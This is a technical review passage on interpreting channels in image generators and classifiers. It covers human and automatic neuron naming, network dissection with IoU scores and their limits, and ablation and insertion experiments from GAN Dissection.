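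The usual way to test a name, which Bau and colleagues also used, is to show raters the top-activating images and ask whether the name fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this rewards names that are too broad. In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" describes the neuron exactly, but "animal" gets the same perfect score because it also fits every top picture, even though it wrongly predicts activity on the other three. The raters' approval of all 201 names in the naming study therefore shows that the names fit the strips, but not that each channel is inactive elsewhere.

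A score that also penalises false predictions avoids this. In the example, intersection over union gives "pet" a 1 and "animal" 0.5, because "animal" covers six pictures and the neuron is active on three of them. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring a name. They deleted half of the name's correct labels or added wrong ones, and only five scores responded properly to both changes. These included intersection over union and the ordinary correlation between the neuron's activity and the presence of the named thing.

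The obstacle is cost, because someone has to judge whether the named thing is present in every picture, including the thousands where it isn't, and people make mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured an error rate of 13% among Mechanical Turk workers. If a thing appears in 10 of 1,000 pictures, a worker with that error rate finds about nine of them and wrongly reports it in about 129 others. The researchers combined several answers according to their reliability and sampled mainly pictures likely to affect the correlation. Together, these steps cut the estimated cost of their comparison of naming methods from $108,000 to $720.

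### Programs that write the descriptions

Having people name every channel of every network is slow, and one or two words may not be enough to describe a channel. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduces MILAN, a program that writes a short phrase for each channel instead.

They began by taking each channel's 15 top-activating images, masking them at the 99th percentile of the channel's values, and asking three people to summarise in one sentence what the highlighted regions showed. The descriptions cover about 20,000 units in seven networks, including two versions of the image generator BigGAN. The version trained on a broad set of everyday objects accounts for 3,744 channels, and the version trained on photographs of places accounts for 4,992.

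When people describe channels in the BigGAN for objects, adjectives make up 8% of their words for the first group of layers and 23% for the last. The BigGAN for places shows a similar rise. People therefore seem to see things in a generator's early channels and qualities such as colour in its late ones. Classifiers tend to show the reverse, with adjectives concentrated in the early layers, nearest the input photograph.

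Annotators often described the same channel differently. For one BigGAN channel, the three descriptions were "top of a building or bus", "bus ceilings" and "variations of bus and train aisles". All three annotators evidently saw the inside of a bus, but one described a surface and another the whole scene. Agreement between annotators averaged only 0.26 and 0.24 for the two BigGANs on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning.

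MILAN learns from these descriptions with two models. One estimates how likely a person is to write description d after seeing the masked images E. The other estimates how likely people are to write d about any channel at all. The program generates 50 candidate phrases and keeps the one with the highest value of

score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

The second term favours phrases that are specific to the channel. Suppose "objects" has a probability of 0.10 given the images and 0.05 in general, while "dog noses" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. "Objects" would score higher on the first term alone. With natural logarithms, the full scores are about −1.70 for "objects" and −1.14 for "dog noses", so the program outputs "dog noses".

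Hernandez and colleagues compared the output with human descriptions of channels that MILAN had not trained on:

| MILAN learned from | Tested on | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the channels of BigGAN (objects) | the rest of that network | 0.49 |
| 90% of the channels of BigGAN (places) | the rest of that network | 0.52 |
| classifiers only | both BigGANs | 0.34 |
| both BigGANs | classifiers | 0.27 |

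The first two scores are higher than the agreement between people. This may be because MILAN's phrases are shorter and draw on a much smaller vocabulary, which could make them closer to a typical human description than two people's descriptions are to each other. MILAN does considerably worse in the third row, which is the realistic case for someone with a new generator and no human descriptions of its channels.

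MILAN's descriptions are sometimes vague and sometimes wrong. People described one BigGAN channel as "sea life", while MILAN's description was "similar color patterns". For a unit in another network, it described the athletes when the highlighted region was the crowd behind them. A more basic problem is that MILAN learns from descriptions by people who saw only top-activating images, and the researchers score it against descriptions by people who saw the same images, so a caption of "sofa" for the ceiling channel would count as a success. Hernandez and colleagues call the descriptions partial and potentially noisy, and cite the BERT illusion as one reason.

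Several later systems kept the basic design. *MAMI* (2024) adapts MILAN to longer descriptions, and *DeViL* (2023) trained a different captioning model on the same human data, raising average BERTScore slightly, from 0.362 to 0.382. *CoSy* (2024) notes that MILAN's dependence on one specially collected dataset limits how far it can generalise beyond that data. Other systems therefore use large models that already connect pictures and text. CLIP-Dissect matches a neuron's activity to words without labelled data, and Describe-and-Dissect has existing language models write a description from the top-activating images.

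Newer methods have not always been better. Oikarinen and colleagues scored descriptions of neurons in two vision models by correlation over all inputs. Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron by a weighted list such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", scored highest, ahead of the methods that use large language models to write fluent phrases. A weighted list can show that a channel responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another, which a single phrase based on the top images tends to miss.

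*Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) applies automatic description to a newer kind of generator. A program takes generated images with the activity of a neuron or feature painted over them in blue, and writes an explanation of what the images share. It then judges whether single images fit that explanation. Single neurons generally scored lower than features extracted from many neurons together, but a few neurons scored extremely well, and these marked connected areas of the image with a stable meaning.

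The highlighting seems to help these programs. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) studied a model that reads both images and text. In early results, adding heatmaps to the top examples typically raised the F1 score of the descriptions by about 0.2. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. In the experiment on human viewers, by contrast, isolating the important patch made no clear difference, although the tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly.

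Other recent work tries to look beyond the most extreme responses. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches with activity scores from 0 to 10, so that weak responses also count as evidence. The model writes an explanation and then predicts the scores from it. MAIA goes further and runs experiments. In the version that *AnyBottle* (2026) uses, the program looks at top examples, creates or edits pictures, measures how the neuron responds, and revises its hypothesis over up to 25 rounds. It could find out in a few steps whether a neuron for "dogs" also responds to a wolf, or to the lawn without the dog.

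This procedure doesn't work directly on a GAN's generator. A researcher can train another network to find a random vector that approximately reproduces a given picture, but Bau and colleagues warn that this adds its own errors. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a method better suited to a generator. It forces a feature inside a model of images and text to be active and has the model describe the result in words, without using top-activating images. In a generator, the same kind of change produces a picture.

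## Measuring overlap with labelled objects

A ceiling channel was wrongly named "sofa" because only its twenty top-activating pictures were considered. A program can instead compare the channel with labelled objects in every picture of the sample, including those where the channel is barely active. This comparison, which researchers call dissection, gives each channel a label and a score for how well the label fits. The score also depends on the size of the mask and the quality of the object labels, so the same score can mean different things for different objects.

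### From a mask to a label

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues start with 1,000 generated pictures and the channel's mask for each. A segmentation model then labels every pixel in the pictures. Other researchers had trained this model on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined and named the objects. The model distinguishes 336 kinds of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.

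That is a short list of parts, so the program adds more. It draws a box around each separate patch of "chair" pixels, for example, and treats the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box as four more concepts. This brings the list to about 1,700.

For a channel u and a concept c, the score is

IoU(u, c) = (pixels in both the mask and c) / (pixels in the mask, in c, or in both)

The program adds up both counts over the whole sample before dividing. In the notation of the paper,

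IoU(u, c) = E|(r↑ > t) ∧ s(x)| / E|(r↑ > t) ∨ s(x)|

Here r↑ is the enlarged feature map of channel u, t is the threshold, s(x) is the region of picture x that the segmentation model labels as c, and E is the average over random vectors.

Suppose a channel's mask covers 600 pixels in each of two pictures. The first picture has 1,000 pixels of trees, 400 of them inside the mask, and the second has no trees. Across both pictures, the mask and the trees share 400 pixels and together cover 1,800 (1,200 in the first and 600 in the second), so the IoU is 400/1,800, or 0.22. For the first picture alone, it would be 0.33. The score falls when the channel is active in pictures without trees or inactive in pictures with them, and a strip of top-activating images shows neither case.

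A layer of 512 channels has nearly 900,000 pairs of channel and concept. The program labels each channel with its best-scoring concept, even if the match is poor, so Bau and colleagues count a label only if the IoU is above 0.05 and the pixel accuracy is above 0.75. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels on which mask and concept agree, including the pixels that lie in neither. In their 2020 paper, their only cut-off was an IoU of 0.04, and their list of 1,825 concepts also included colours.

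The 0.04 cut-off comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), which introduced the method for image classifiers. It reports that other cut-offs change how many channels get a label but not the qualitative results. A longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds that the ranking of networks stays stable.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the 0.04 threshold is surprisingly low and given without justification, and that even the best channels shown reach only about 0.3. A stable ranking only partly answers this, because it supports comparisons between networks but doesn't show that the label fits a particular channel with an IoU of 0.05.

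### What the channels match

Channel 65 of layer3 in a dining-room generator has an IoU of 0.34 with "table", and channel 37 of layer4 in a living-room generator has an IoU of 0.29 with "sofa". Both are among the examples Bau and colleagues chose for *GAN Dissection*.

To interpret these values, suppose the mask and the tables cover the same number of pixels, and a share f of each lies inside the other. Then IoU = f / (2 − f). An IoU of 0.34 corresponds to an f of about 0.51, so about half of the mask lies on tables and about half of the table area lies in the mask. For the sofa channel, f would be about 0.45, and at the cut-off of 0.05 it would be just under 0.10.

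With an overlap of only half, the mask is far from tracing the tables' outlines. But the tables under it differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, and Bau and colleagues found no obvious common feature except that they were all tables. This is evidence against the simplest alternative, that the channel corresponds to a particular pattern of pixels, such as brown wood grain.

The labels also suit the scenes each generator produces. A kitchen generator has channels that match stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator has separate channels for a person's head and body. Many channels often get the same label. For example, 65 of the 512 channels in the living-room layer match sofas.

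The labels that channels match depend strongly on the layer. In a living-room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no object channels in the first layer, apart from two that tend to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 have many channels that match objects and their parts, with the greatest variety in layers 4 to 6. From layer 10 onwards, channels mostly match materials, edges and colours.

Some of this could come from the resolution of the grids. The first layer has only 4×4 cells, each corresponding to a 64-pixel square of the image, and a mask that coarse can hardly match a lamp, which is small and changes position from image to image. A ceiling is large and nearly always in the same place, so it is among the easiest objects for a 4×4 grid to match. The later decline in object channels needs another explanation, since the grids keep getting finer.

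In the 2020 paper's kitchen generator, matches peak at layer5, where Bau and colleagues report 19 channels that match objects, 41 that match parts, 1 that matches a material and 6 that match colours. These figures may count distinct concepts rather than channels, because many channels matched "oven" and "chair" and the paper's figures for its scene classifier count distinct concepts. In the classifier, object labels are most numerous in the last convolutional layer, which matches 51 kinds of object and only 22 parts.

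More of the generator's channels match parts than objects, while the reverse is true of the classifier. The list of concepts contains over four times as many parts as objects, which gives parts more chances to be the best match. But the list was the same for both networks, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Bau and colleagues also tested one label without using position. Channel 314 in the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. They used its highest value in each picture to predict whether the picture contained a large window, one covering more than 5% of the image. On 800 pictures with such a window and 800 without, a simple threshold was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The generator often produced large windows while the channel stayed below the threshold. A high value is therefore decent evidence of a large window, but a low value is much weaker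 evidence that there isn't one.

Researchers can use the same counts to track how a generator changes during training. At successive checkpoints of a bedroom generator, Bau and colleagues found that more layer4 channels matched objects, the labels covered more kinds of object, and the average IoU rose.

They also compared three versions of the Progressive GAN. The second version gives the discriminator a measure of how much the pictures in a batch differ, which helps it detect when the generator keeps producing the same thing. Channels in this version matched over 40% more different objects, parts and materials than in the first. The third version adds the division by the root mean square in each cell, and the number of matching channels rose by another 19%.

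In both comparisons, the pictures became more realistic as the counts rose. A better generator may divide a scene more neatly among its channels, or it may just produce pictures that a segmentation model can label more reliably, especially since a Progressive GAN's early checkpoints produce low-resolution pictures. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, and Bau and colleagues say that dissection is not meant for ranking GANs by quality.

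### How the size of the mask limits the score

Let the mask cover a share m of all pixels in the sample and the concept a share q, and let o be the share that lies in both. Then

IoU = o / (m + q − o)

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, which sets an upper limit:

IoU ≤ (smaller of m and q) / (larger of m and q)

If the mask has nothing to do with the concept, o is about m × q, and the score is

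IoU = mq / (m + q − mq)

Rearranging the definition gives the share of the mask that must lie on the concept to reach a given IoU:

o / m = IoU × (1 + q/m) / (1 + IoU)

The 2020 masks cover about 1% of the pixels. For m = 1% and the cut-off of 0.04, the formulas give:

| Concept covers | Highest possible IoU | IoU if unrelated | Share of the mask needed on the concept | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
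| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.001 | 4% | 42 times |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.005 | 8% | 7.7 times |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.008 | 23% | 4.6 times |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.009 | 42% | 4.2 times |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 81% | 4.0 times |
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.010 | 100% | 4.0 times |

The same cut-off therefore requires very different amounts of overlap, depending on how much of the pictures an object covers. If walls cover a fifth of a kitchen generator's pictures, a channel with 75% of its mask on walls gets no "wall" label. If kettles cover 1%, a channel with only 8% of its mask on kettles gets the "kettle" label. Nothing that covers more than a quarter of the pixels can become a label. The kettle channel looks better in the last column, since 8% is nearly eight times what chance would give.

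A channel can also match an object well and still score low. The airplane channel in the scene classifier has an IoU of only 0.09, yet Bau and colleagues could use it to pick out airplane photographs from a different collection with 85.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else). The classifier's photographs come in equal numbers from 365 kinds of scene, five of which have to do with aviation. If airplanes filled a tenth of the pixels in those five kinds and appeared nowhere else, they would cover about 0.14% of all pixels, and a 1% mask could score at most 0.14. A score of 0.09 would then mean that the channel was active over about two thirds of all airplane pixels. Most of its mask would still lie elsewhere, because the mask covers seven times as many pixels as airplanes do.

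Small masks also favour parts over whole objects. If ovens cover 4% of the pixels and a 1% mask lies entirely within their top halves, the IoU is 0.25 with "oven" and 0.50 with "top of oven". This may inflate the kitchen generator's count of parts, although the classifier's masks followed the same rule and matched more objects.

*GAN Dissection* avoids much of the problem because it fits each threshold to the concept. A score of 0.34 is possible only if the mask is between about a third and three times the size of the tables. With a top-1% mask, the same channel could not score above 0.10 on tables that covered 10% of the pixels. For the same reason, the dining-table channel is not directly comparable with the 30 classifier channels that Bau, Zhou and colleagues show on the project page for *Network Dissection*. Those channels score between 0.058 and 0.293, but their masks come from the top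 0.5% of each channel's values.

Larger masks produce a higher IoU by chance. If a mask and an unrelated concept each cover 20% of the pixels, their IoU is 0.11, over twice the cut-off. The second condition rejects this match because the two regions agree on only 68% of the pixels. At 10% each, however, unrelated regions have an IoU of 0.053 and agree on 82% of the pixels, which satisfies both conditions. An unrelated channel would pass only if its threshold happened to produce a mask of about that size, so this is probably uncommon.

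The regular layout of rooms is a more serious problem than pure chance. Suppose ceilings fill 15% of the pixels and always lie within the top fifth of the picture. A channel whose mask covers that fifth of every picture, regardless of what is there, would then have an IoU of 0.75 with "ceiling". A researcher could check for this by scoring each mask against the labels of a different picture. If the IoU hardly drops, the channel is matching a place in the frame. The two ceiling channels in the first layer would be good candidates for this test.

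Another remedy is to divide each score by its chance value. Zhao, Lin and Zhu (2026), in *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment*, do this for CORnet-S, a network whose four main blocks resemble successive areas of the primate visual system. They label its channels using top-0.5% masks and the concepts from *Network Dissection*, and accept a label when the IoU is at least five times the value for a random mask. By the formulas above, a concept that covers 1% of the pixels must contain about 5% of the mask, and one that covers 20% must contain nearly all of it. The labels are colours and simple textures in the first block, mainly textures in the second, parts of objects in the third and whole objects in the fourth.

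This version puts rare and common concepts on the same scale, but it can't label anything that covers much more than a fifth of the pixels. Random masks don't reproduce the layout of a room, so it would not reveal that a channel always marks the top of the frame.

### How good are the labels?

The segmentation model's labels are treated as the correct answers, but the model makes a lot of mistakes. According to the 2020 paper, its mean IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. This mean counts every class equally, so hundreds of rare objects pull it down, and the model probably does better on common objects such as sofas and beds.

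The segmentation model's mistakes can lower a channel's score, or raise it if the channel shares them. A channel active on exactly the pixels of every lamp would score only 0.3 if the segmentation model's lamps had an IoU of 0.3 with the real ones. If the model labels every pale flat area near the top of a room as ceiling, a channel that is active on those areas will look like an excellent ceiling channel.

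A comparison with human annotation suggests that errors like these affect the labels more than the scores. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) dissected 512 channels of a scene classifier twice, once with ADE20K's human-made outlines and once with outlines from a segmentation model that accepts any list of words. They divided each channel's values into five ranges and labelled each range with a short logical formula, such as "(cat and white) or dog". In the highest range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human outlines and 0.079 with the model's, but the two methods shared only 56% of their labels, compared with 82% to 91% in the three lowest ranges.

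Some of the disagreements were errors by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. More often, the two labels were closely related. One channel was labelled "CD player" using the human outlines and "video player" using the model's. In other cases, the right word was missing from the list of labels. Another channel seemed to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K has no label for, so both methods produced words like "trade name". When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, the new label included them and the IoU rose.

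They also show that a high score can mislead. They used ADE20K's photographs of streets and rooms to dissect a bird-species classifier that had been trained only on birds. One channel matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328, about as high as the dining-table channel's score. Presumably the channel was responding to some colour or texture that pool tables share with bird photographs. This exact mismatch can't occur with a generator, which is dissected on its own images, but the example shows that a channel can score above 0.3 for an object the network never learned.

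Generated pictures may be unfamiliar to the segmentation model, which was trained on photographs. An early or poor generator produces images that don't resemble any photograph. Bau and colleagues encountered this problem when they dissected a bedroom generator of an older design, WGAN-GP. Many of its pictures were badly distorted, and although it was meant to generate bedrooms, channels received labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building".

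They dealt with it by leaving out channels that go with unrealistic pictures. They measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of the features an image classifier computes for two sets of pictures. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. In a related procedure for finding faulty channels, they generated 200,000 pictures, took the 10,000 on which a channel was most active, and compared these with 50,000 real photographs. For the bedroom generator, they ignored every channel with an FID of 55 or more, which left fewer irrelevant labels.

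The FID filter is crude. The right cut-off depends on the generator, and a low FID doesn't guarantee that the segmentation model has labelled the images correctly. In a test on another generator, only half of the 20 channels with the worst FID were among the 20 that people had picked for visible flaws. The filter also removes a channel instead of correcting its label, so a channel that represented beds would be left out of the count if the generator drew beds badly.

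### Agreement with human names

The naming study on the living-room generator allows a check on all these errors together. People had agreed on names for 201 channels. Dissection gave 154 of these a label with an IoU above 0.05, and 104 of those labels were the same word people had used. Most of the other 50 were close, according to Bau and colleagues. For example, dissection gave "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", "curtain" for "window", and "painting" for "picture".

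"Painting" and "picture" differ only in wording, but a curtain and a window are different objects. Because curtains usually hang in front of windows, the two are barely distinguishable on an 8×8 grid, and a channel for either one could get a similar score for both.

Workers also rated the labels from dissection. Most workers accepted 149 of the 154 labels (97%), though raters are lenient towards broad names. The other five labels were disagreements like those over "sofa" and "ceiling".

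The 47 channels that people could name but dissection couldn't label are a different kind of failure. Some, like the letterbox channel, match concepts that the segmentation model has no label for. Others could match large concepts, or objects that the model segments poorly.

Bau and colleagues don't report how many of the remaining 311 channels also received a confident label, so we can't tell how often dissection names a channel in which people see no single thing. The study shows that dissection usually finds the right word when there is an obvious one. That is useful, but it is little evidence about the false labels that a cut-off of 0.05 might allow.

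### Testing the score itself

Even with perfect labels, IoU might be a poor way to summarise the match. Oikarinen and colleagues tested IoU and other scores on neurons in vision and language models, deleting correct labels in one test and adding wrong ones in another. A score passed only if it dropped in both tests for more than 90% of the neurons.

| Score | Drops when labels are missing | Drops when labels are added | Ranking of correct names |
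|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |

The first five scores also passed on simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly. Accuracy failed both tests. When a concept is rare, nearly all inputs contain neither the concept nor any activity, so accuracy stays high regardless of the remaining inputs. The pixel-accuracy condition in *GAN Dissection* has the same weakness. If lamps cover 1% of the pixels, an empty mask agrees with the lamp labels on 99% of pixels. However, Bau and colleagues never used accuracy alone, and as a second condition it removes large masks that match large concepts by chance.

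The last column comes from a harder test. For some neurons the correct name is known in advance, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every neuron with every candidate name and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking. IoU did reasonably well but came behind the three scores that use a neuron's actual values. They think that turning activity into yes or no throws away useful information, and that no single threshold suits all neurons. (F1 and IoU always produce the same ranking, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).)

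None of the tests involved a GAN, and most scored whole pictures or words instead of pixels. The reason for IoU's disadvantage should still apply to GANs, since a generator's next layer uses the moderate and negative values that a mask discards. A correlation between the enlarged feature map and the labels would use those values and wouldn't need a threshold, but the segmentation model's mistakes would still affect it.

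### From a concept to its features

Segmentation models have improved a great deal since 2020, and newer work uses them on larger generators. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, studies SDXL-Turbo, a diffusion model that makes pictures from text. He starts with a concept such as "horse" and looks for the parts of the network that match it, rather than asking what each channel matches. These parts are not channels but features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity in terms of many more signals, only a few of which are active at any one place.

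The outlines come from SAM 3, a segmentation model that accepts a word and marks whatever matches it, so the concepts aren't limited to a fixed list. Baker shrinks each outline to the size of the layer's grid, whereas dissection enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. A cell is labelled "horse" if more than half of its pixels fall inside the horse's outline. Shrinking the outline avoids drawing contours that the layer doesn't contain, but a horse that fills less than half of every cell it touches is left out of the labels.

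Baker ranks features by a difference instead of IoU. He takes each feature's share of all the activity inside the outlines of horses and subtracts its share inside the outlines of the other 19 kinds of object in the study. A feature that is equally active on everything scores about zero. He then looks for the smallest number of top-ranked features, up to 64, that lets a simple classifier tell horse cells from the background nearly as well as it can with all the features. This number depends on the concept, so he doesn't have to assume that one feature is enough.

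## Switching channels off and on

A matching heatmap doesn't show that a channel helps to draw the object. Suppose later layers draw a tree from the values of channel A, while channel B is high in the same cells but has weights close to zero in the next layer. A and B would have the same heatmap, mask and IoU with "tree". To tell them apart, a researcher has to change one of them, leave the rest of the layer unchanged and look at the new picture.

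Switching channels off or on is easy in a generator. The researcher runs the first part, h, up to the chosen layer, overwrites some of that layer's output numbers, and runs the second part, f, on the result. The random vector and the weights stay the same, so any difference between the old picture and the new one comes from the overwritten numbers. Bau points out that "cause" here refers only to the network's own computation, not to cause and effect in the world.

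### Bedrooms without windows

The idea is older than dissection. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to remove the windows from a DCGAN that had learned from about three million photographs of bedrooms. They generated 150 pictures and drew 52 boxes around windows by hand. Then they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates from the channel values r₁, r₂, … in one cell how likely that cell is to lie on a window:

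probability of a window = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …)))

Radford and colleagues worked in the second-highest convolutional layer, using cells inside the boxes as examples of windows and random cells from the same pictures as examples of everything else. They counted every channel with a positive weight w as window-related, 200 in total. They then dropped these channels at every position and generated new random bedrooms with and without them.

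Most of the windows disappeared or turned into objects that look similar, such as doors and mirrors. The layout of the rooms stayed much the same, but the pictures got worse. Radford and colleagues took this as a sign that the generator represents the layout of a scene separately from the objects in it.

Even if no channel had anything to do with windows, chance differences in the sample would give about half of them positive weights. Many of the 200 channels may therefore have had little to do with windows, which could be why the quality fell. The regression can also miss relevant channels. When two channels carry the same information, it may give one a large positive weight and the other a slightly negative one, and the second would have stayed on.

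Radford and colleagues judged the result by eye and reported no comparison with switching off 200 random channels, so we can't tell how many windows that would have destroyed. The layout survived, though, which suggests that the damage didn't extend to the whole image.

### Ablation and insertion

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues made the test more selective and put a number on the outcome. They choose a set of channels U and a set of grid positions P, and call the remaining numbers of the layer "rest". Ablation forces the chosen numbers to zero, and insertion forces them to a high value k:

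original picture: x = f(r at U and P, rest)

ablated picture: xₐ = f(0, rest)

inserted picture: xᵢ = f(k, rest)

The value k depends on the channel and the object. For doors, it is the channel's average value in cells where the generator has drawn a door, with each cell weighted by how much of it the door fills. If a channel has the value 6 in a cell that the door fills completely and 2 in a cell that it half fills, k is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 4.7. In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues instead used each channel's top-1% mask threshold.

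The set U causes an object, in their definition, if the object appears in xᵢ and disappears from xₐ. A segmentation model measures both. With s_c(x) equal to 1 wherever the model finds object c in picture x, and 0 elsewhere, the average causal effect is

δ(U → c) = ( E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)] ) / E[s_c(x)]

where E is an average over random vectors and positions. Suppose doors normally fill 2% of the pixels, 3% after insertion and 0.5% after ablation. The effect is (3 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. The division makes rare and common objects comparable. If another set of channels moved the sky between 33% and 24% around a normal 30%, the raw difference would be 9 points, far more than for doors, but the effect would be only 0.3.

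Because δ adds the effects of insertion and ablation, it can be high when only one of them has an effect. Channels that tripled the doors when inserted but did nothing when ablated would score 2. Reporting the two effects separately is therefore more informative, and Bau and colleagues mostly do this in their main results, using ablation for trees and furniture and insertion for doors.

### Choosing twenty channels

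The formula works for a single channel, but Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on several. Trying every set of 20 is hopeless, so they replaced the yes-or-no choice with a dial α for each channel, running from 0 (leave the channel alone) to 1 (full intervention):

partly ablated value = (1 − α) × r

partly inserted value = α × k + (1 − α) × r

A channel with the value 4, a k of 12 and a dial at 0.25 gets the value 3 in the ablated picture and 6 in the inserted one. Small turns of the dials now produce small changes in the effect, so gradient descent can find good settings. It minimises

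−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂

in which ‖α‖₂ is the length of the list of all 512 dials and λ sets how heavily that length counts. The dials start in proportion to each channel's IoU with the object, with the best match at 1.

Rare objects require a careful choice of training cells, because in most cells of a church picture no setting would produce a door. Bau and colleagues chose half of the cells from places that already had a door. The other half had no door but would get one if all 512 channels were set to their door values. After training, they kept the 20 channels with the highest dial settings.

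They chose the number 20 so that they could compare objects and generators on equal terms. The penalty doesn't necessarily lead to the smallest possible set of channels. Suppose two interchangeable channels have dials that must add up to 1 to remove an object. Putting everything on one channel gives a length of 1, and splitting it equally gives 0.71, so the penalty is lower when both are used. This suits a search for all the channels involved, but it can't show that one would have been enough.

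### Trees, and the walls behind them

In their 2020 tree experiment, Bau and colleagues took the 20 layer4 channels of the church generator with the highest IoU for trees, without running the optimisation. Setting these channels to zero cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 random pictures. Trees became fewer and smaller, while the buildings stayed as they were.

That is a large effect for 4% of the layer, and it means that at least one of the 20 channels helps produce the trees. However, 46.7% of the tree pixels remain. Since f has no input apart from the layer, the other 492 channels must be enough to produce those.

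Where a tree had hidden part of a church, the new picture shows walls and windows. Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator had computed more of the building than the final picture needed, and that it models a scene as more than a flat pattern of visible pixels. This would be remarkable, since the discriminator evaluates only finished pictures.

I am less sure that the wall was already there. The ten convolutions after layer4 could extend a façade into the gap from the parts visible on either side, without any record of the hidden part. Zeroing the tree channels also strengthens whatever is left in the cell, because the next layer divides the values there by their root mean square. If 20 tree channels have the value 5 and the other 492 have the value 1, zeroing the tree channels lowers the root mean square from 1.39 to 0.98. After the division, the other channels are 42% stronger than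 before, and so is any faint signal for brickwork among them.

One could test this by replacing the numbers in the tree's cells with those from a tree in another picture, then switching the tree channels off. If the same windows appeared behind the tree, the later layers would be generating them from the surroundings. If different windows appeared, the cells must have contained information about the windows.

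### Objects that stay

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used the optimisation to find 20 channels for each of five kinds of object in a conference-room generator. They then ablated each set and measured how many pixels this removed over 1,000 pictures. The ablations removed most of the people, curtains and windows. They made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely removed them entirely.

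How well ablation removes an object depends on the scene as well as the object. Ablating 20 window channels removed windows well in the conference room generator but less well in four others, and windows were about as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or turned into paintings, as in the 2015 experiment.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easy to remove when the generator has learned to produce scenes both with and without it. Some conference rooms have people and others don't, but nearly all have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. A generator that never had to produce a conference room without chairs may be unable to.

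Another possible explanation is that ablating 20 channels is not enough to remove the chairs. Layer4 of the living-room generator has 65 channels that match sofas, so 20 would be less than a third of them. If chairs in a conference room depend on as many channels, most of those channels remain active after the ablation. Common objects probably occupy more channels, in which case both explanations predict the same result. Ablating 40, 60 and 80 channels would help to tell them apart, provided that the rest of the room stayed intact.

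### Where a door can appear

Insertion switches channels on, and its effect depends heavily on the surroundings. Bau and colleagues set 20 door channels in layer4 of the church generator to their high values in a single cell. On a building, this often produced a door. The inserted values were the same each time, but the doors differed in size, material, style and the direction they faced, and each suited its building. On the project page, a big stone wall gets a heavy door and a little hut gets a small curtain. The 20 channels therefore specify little more than the presence of a door, and the rest of the layer determines what it looks like.

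In most other places nothing happened. For the larger test of 2020, Bau and colleagues used the 20 channels with the highest IoU for doors. They tried to insert a door at each of the 64 cells in 10,000 pictures, 640,000 insertions in all, and counted the new door pixels each time. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially on top of an existing window, but were nearly impossible to add in trees or in the sky. Sometimes the new pixels only enlarged an existing door, but they were counted in the same way as those of a new door.

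Anyone can repeat such experiments in GAN Paint, a demonstration program by the same group. Each of its buttons ("door", "brick" and so on) controls 20 channels. Painting with a button forces its channels on in the cells under the brush, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example, a user paints a dome onto a church, and the program replaces the steeple with a dome that joins properly to the building. A door painted on the sky usually has no effect, which illustrates the rule.

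### Following the signal through later layers

An inserted door that never appears must get lost somewhere between layer4 and the picture. To find out where, Bau and colleagues inserted the 20 door channels in single cells and compared every later layer with its state in the original picture. For each layer they computed

change = average over channels of ( |new value − old value| / average size of that channel's values )

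The division keeps channels with large values from dominating. The change grew with each layer up to layer12, then declined. At layer14, the last layer before the colour output, the insertion's effect was stronger where the cell was near a building than where it was near trees or sky.

So the later layers keep or suppress the door signal, depending on what else is nearby. The measurements don't show how the suppression works, and Bau and colleagues list this among the questions they could not answer.

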